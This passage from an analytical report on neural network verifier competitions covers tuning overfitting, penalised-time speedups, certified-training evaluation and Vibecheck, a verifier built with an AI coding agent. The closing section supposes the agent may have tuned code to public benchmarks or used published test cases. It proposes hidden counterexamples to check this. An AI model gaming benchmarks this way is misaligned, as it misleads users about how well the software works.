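| MIPVerify | mnistnet (MNIST) | 1.57% | 1.38% | 1.6-fold |
| Venus | SDPdMLPA (MNIST) | 9.76% | 6.10% | 10.3-fold |
| Venus | mnistnet (MNIST) | 1.63% | 0.58% | 7.3-fold |
| Venus | ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 3.0-fold |

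The last column overstates the gain in speed on a typical instance. Penalised time counts each timeout as ten times the limit and leaves out instances that no setup solved. In the third row, the default averaged 6,534 seconds by this measure and the portfolio 636, but about 5,800 of the default's seconds are penalties for 379 timeouts. On the instances it solved, the default averaged roughly 760 seconds, less than twice the portfolio's average of roughly 410 on those it solved. The portfolio's main benefit was solving instances on which the default timed out.

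The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. König's headline 4.7-fold reduction for the first row is relative to the default solver running on 32 processor cores. Running the default on a single core, with no other change, removed about half of its penalised time. For ACAS Xu, the difference in timeouts is one instance.

König used a portfolio because no single group of settings was significantly better than the default on average. A group of settings could solve one instance 500 times faster than the default but time out on another that the default could solve. This happened within sets of similar problems, including images run through the same network. A competition team that chooses one group of settings per benchmark may therefore gain less than these figures suggest, unless its tool can also adapt to each instance.

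Nearly all the images in the final measurements had not been used in the search, but the networks were the same. The experiment therefore compares default and tuned settings only on networks used in the search, the left-hand column of the example above. König reports no test of the settings found for one MNIST network on the other, although both portfolios existed.

There is weak evidence that tuning by Venus's developers helped mainly on networks they had studied. They had published recommended settings for the verifier itself on mnistnet and ACAS Xu, and König used these in the baseline. They had published none for SDPdMLPA, so König used the general defaults there, and the portfolio gained the most on that network. The evidence is weak because MIPVerify also gained more on SDPdMLPA, which is harder to verify and so leaves more timeouts to remove.

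Neither verifier is close to the best today, and these factors may not apply to α,β-CROWN, which relies much less on an outside solver. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos studied that verifier in a 2026 paper, *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN*. In SuperSimple's entry, Ladner and colleagues cite the paper on how complex the leading verifiers are to configure.

#### A comparison from certified training

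Researchers who train networks to be provably robust face a similar problem, because they commonly choose training settings using the same test images on which they report their final results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) measures the effect on CIFAR-10 by running the search for settings in two ways. One search judged each candidate on the test images, while the other judged it on a fifth of the training images, set aside for this purpose, and used the test images only at the end.

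For every trade-off between accuracy and proved robustness that the second search reached, the first reached a better one. The team concludes that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. But if the networks in the second search learned from only the remaining four fifths of the images, the smaller training set may explain part of the gap.

The fixed sets in the competition, such as ACAS Xu, resemble the first search, since teams can test their settings on the exact instances that will be scored. Benchmarks with newly drawn images are closer to the second. But both searches used CIFAR-10 images, so we can't use the size of the gap to predict results on a different dataset or type of network.

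The same study also found that some of the apparent progress since 2020 came from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned older ones. With 300 tuning trials per method, CROWN-IBP, a training method from 2020, exceeded its best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by almost 6 percentage points. The competition largely avoids unequal tuning because each team prepares its own tool, though some teams have more time for this than others.

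### Networks that the tools were not prepared for

α,β-CROWN's most encouraging result is on Kaulen's provably robust image classifiers, where it timed out in only 5% of 60,000 checks with default settings. These classifiers were not yet in the competition, so the result belongs in the top-right cell (default settings, new networks). However, the networks were trained to be easy to verify, and nobody has published a run with specially tuned settings for comparison.

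The time limit of 1,000 seconds was also generous, but this probably matters less. In experiments with the same kind of network, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that a limit of 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the best trade-offs unchanged and reduced the total verification time for one training method from 1,311 hours to 208.

The competition's own new benchmarks are a weaker test, because teams have at least a few weeks to prepare for them. In 2024 α,β-CROWN had or shared the top score on LinearizeNN, safeNLP and CORA, all new benchmarks from other groups. It therefore doesn't need years of work on a benchmark to do well. But its rivals had equally little time to prepare, and it is unknown how it would have done with no preparation.

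SAT ReLU may come closer to testing tools on unfamiliar networks. Each of its logic formulas has its own network. If the final run used newly drawn formulas, the three tools that settled every instance in 2025 did so on networks their developers had never seen. But these networks are so alike that tool settings that suit one would probably suit the rest.

In the same year, NeuralSAT earned 89% of the possible points on the regular track and about 14% on the extended track, which its team had not listed. Most of this gap probably comes from features that the tool lacked, not from overfitted settings. A fair test of overfitting would need new networks made only of layers that the tool already supports.

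Even on such networks, a change in the ranking would not prove overfitting. One of the propositions published with *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification* is that the state of the art consists of several algorithms, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. If tool A is better on narrow, deep networks and tool B on wide, shallow ones, their ranking will depend on the mix of networks even if neither team has tuned anything. Evidence of overfitting has to come from running the same tool with different settings, or from an unexpected drop in performance on networks that closely resemble the old ones.

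Teams freeze a copy of their verifier for each competition, so anyone could test whether results carry over by running the 2025 copies on networks that first appeared in 2026. Teams could not have prepared those copies for the new networks. The obvious candidate is Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark, the only one of the five new benchmarks also available in the old property format. Kaulen selected its instances by α,β-CROWN's running time, so a random sample of images for the same six networks would be fairer.

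### Vibecheck: second place in two months

Vibecheck finished second in 2026, in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person describes what the software should do and an AI system writes the code. Both were also on the team behind nnenum, which has competed since 2020.

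| 2026 results | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular track score, of 2,400 | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 489.3 |
| Extended track score, of 600 | 600.0 | 574.0 | – |
| Properties proved, regular track | 1,982 | 1,947 | 683 |
| Violations found, regular track | 1,182 | 1,161 | 695 |
| Answers marked wrong, regular track | 1 | 0 | 58 |

Vibecheck, a two-month project, overtook every established verifier except one. It earned 97% of the winner's score on the main ranking, and the gap of 65.4 points is less than a tool can earn on a single benchmark. The comparison with nnenum isn't quite fair, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and its team listed only 12 benchmarks.

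There are good reasons to suspect that the benchmarks shaped the tool. A coding agent can change a program, run it on thousands of practice instances, keep the change if more of them succeed, and repeat this far more often than a person would. This can produce a rule that helps only on networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs just as easily as a generally better algorithm. All 25 benchmarks from 2025 were public before the year began, and Bak had helped write several of them.

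However, Vibecheck's techniques are mostly general and well known. Ladner and colleagues list bound propagation, several ways of representing sets of possible outputs, integer programming, and a method of optimising bounds modelled on α-CROWN, an improved version of CROWN. The developers added a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which they describe as "maybe new". Published papers explain most of them, and many of the techniques have open-source code. If the agent mainly combined them well, the tool should also work on other networks of the same types. The final run used random instances, so the score is unlikely to come from stored answers.

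Vibecheck's entry in the competition report doesn't describe how the developers used the benchmarks during those two months or mention any trial on networks from outside the competition. It refers readers to Bak's July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, for an account of the development. The final scores don't show whether the tool would work equally well on other networks or do much worse.

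The absence of wrong answers is only partly reassuring, since a false proof goes unnoticed when no other tool finds a counterexample. Because an AI agent wrote Vibecheck's code quickly, a larger test with known but hidden counterexamples would be especially useful. Zhou and colleagues' original 26 networks would be a start, though their test cases are now public and a coding agent could be using those too. Newly trained networks with new planted counterexamples, kept private until the run, would test both Vibecheck's soundness and whether its performance depends on benchmarks available during its development.
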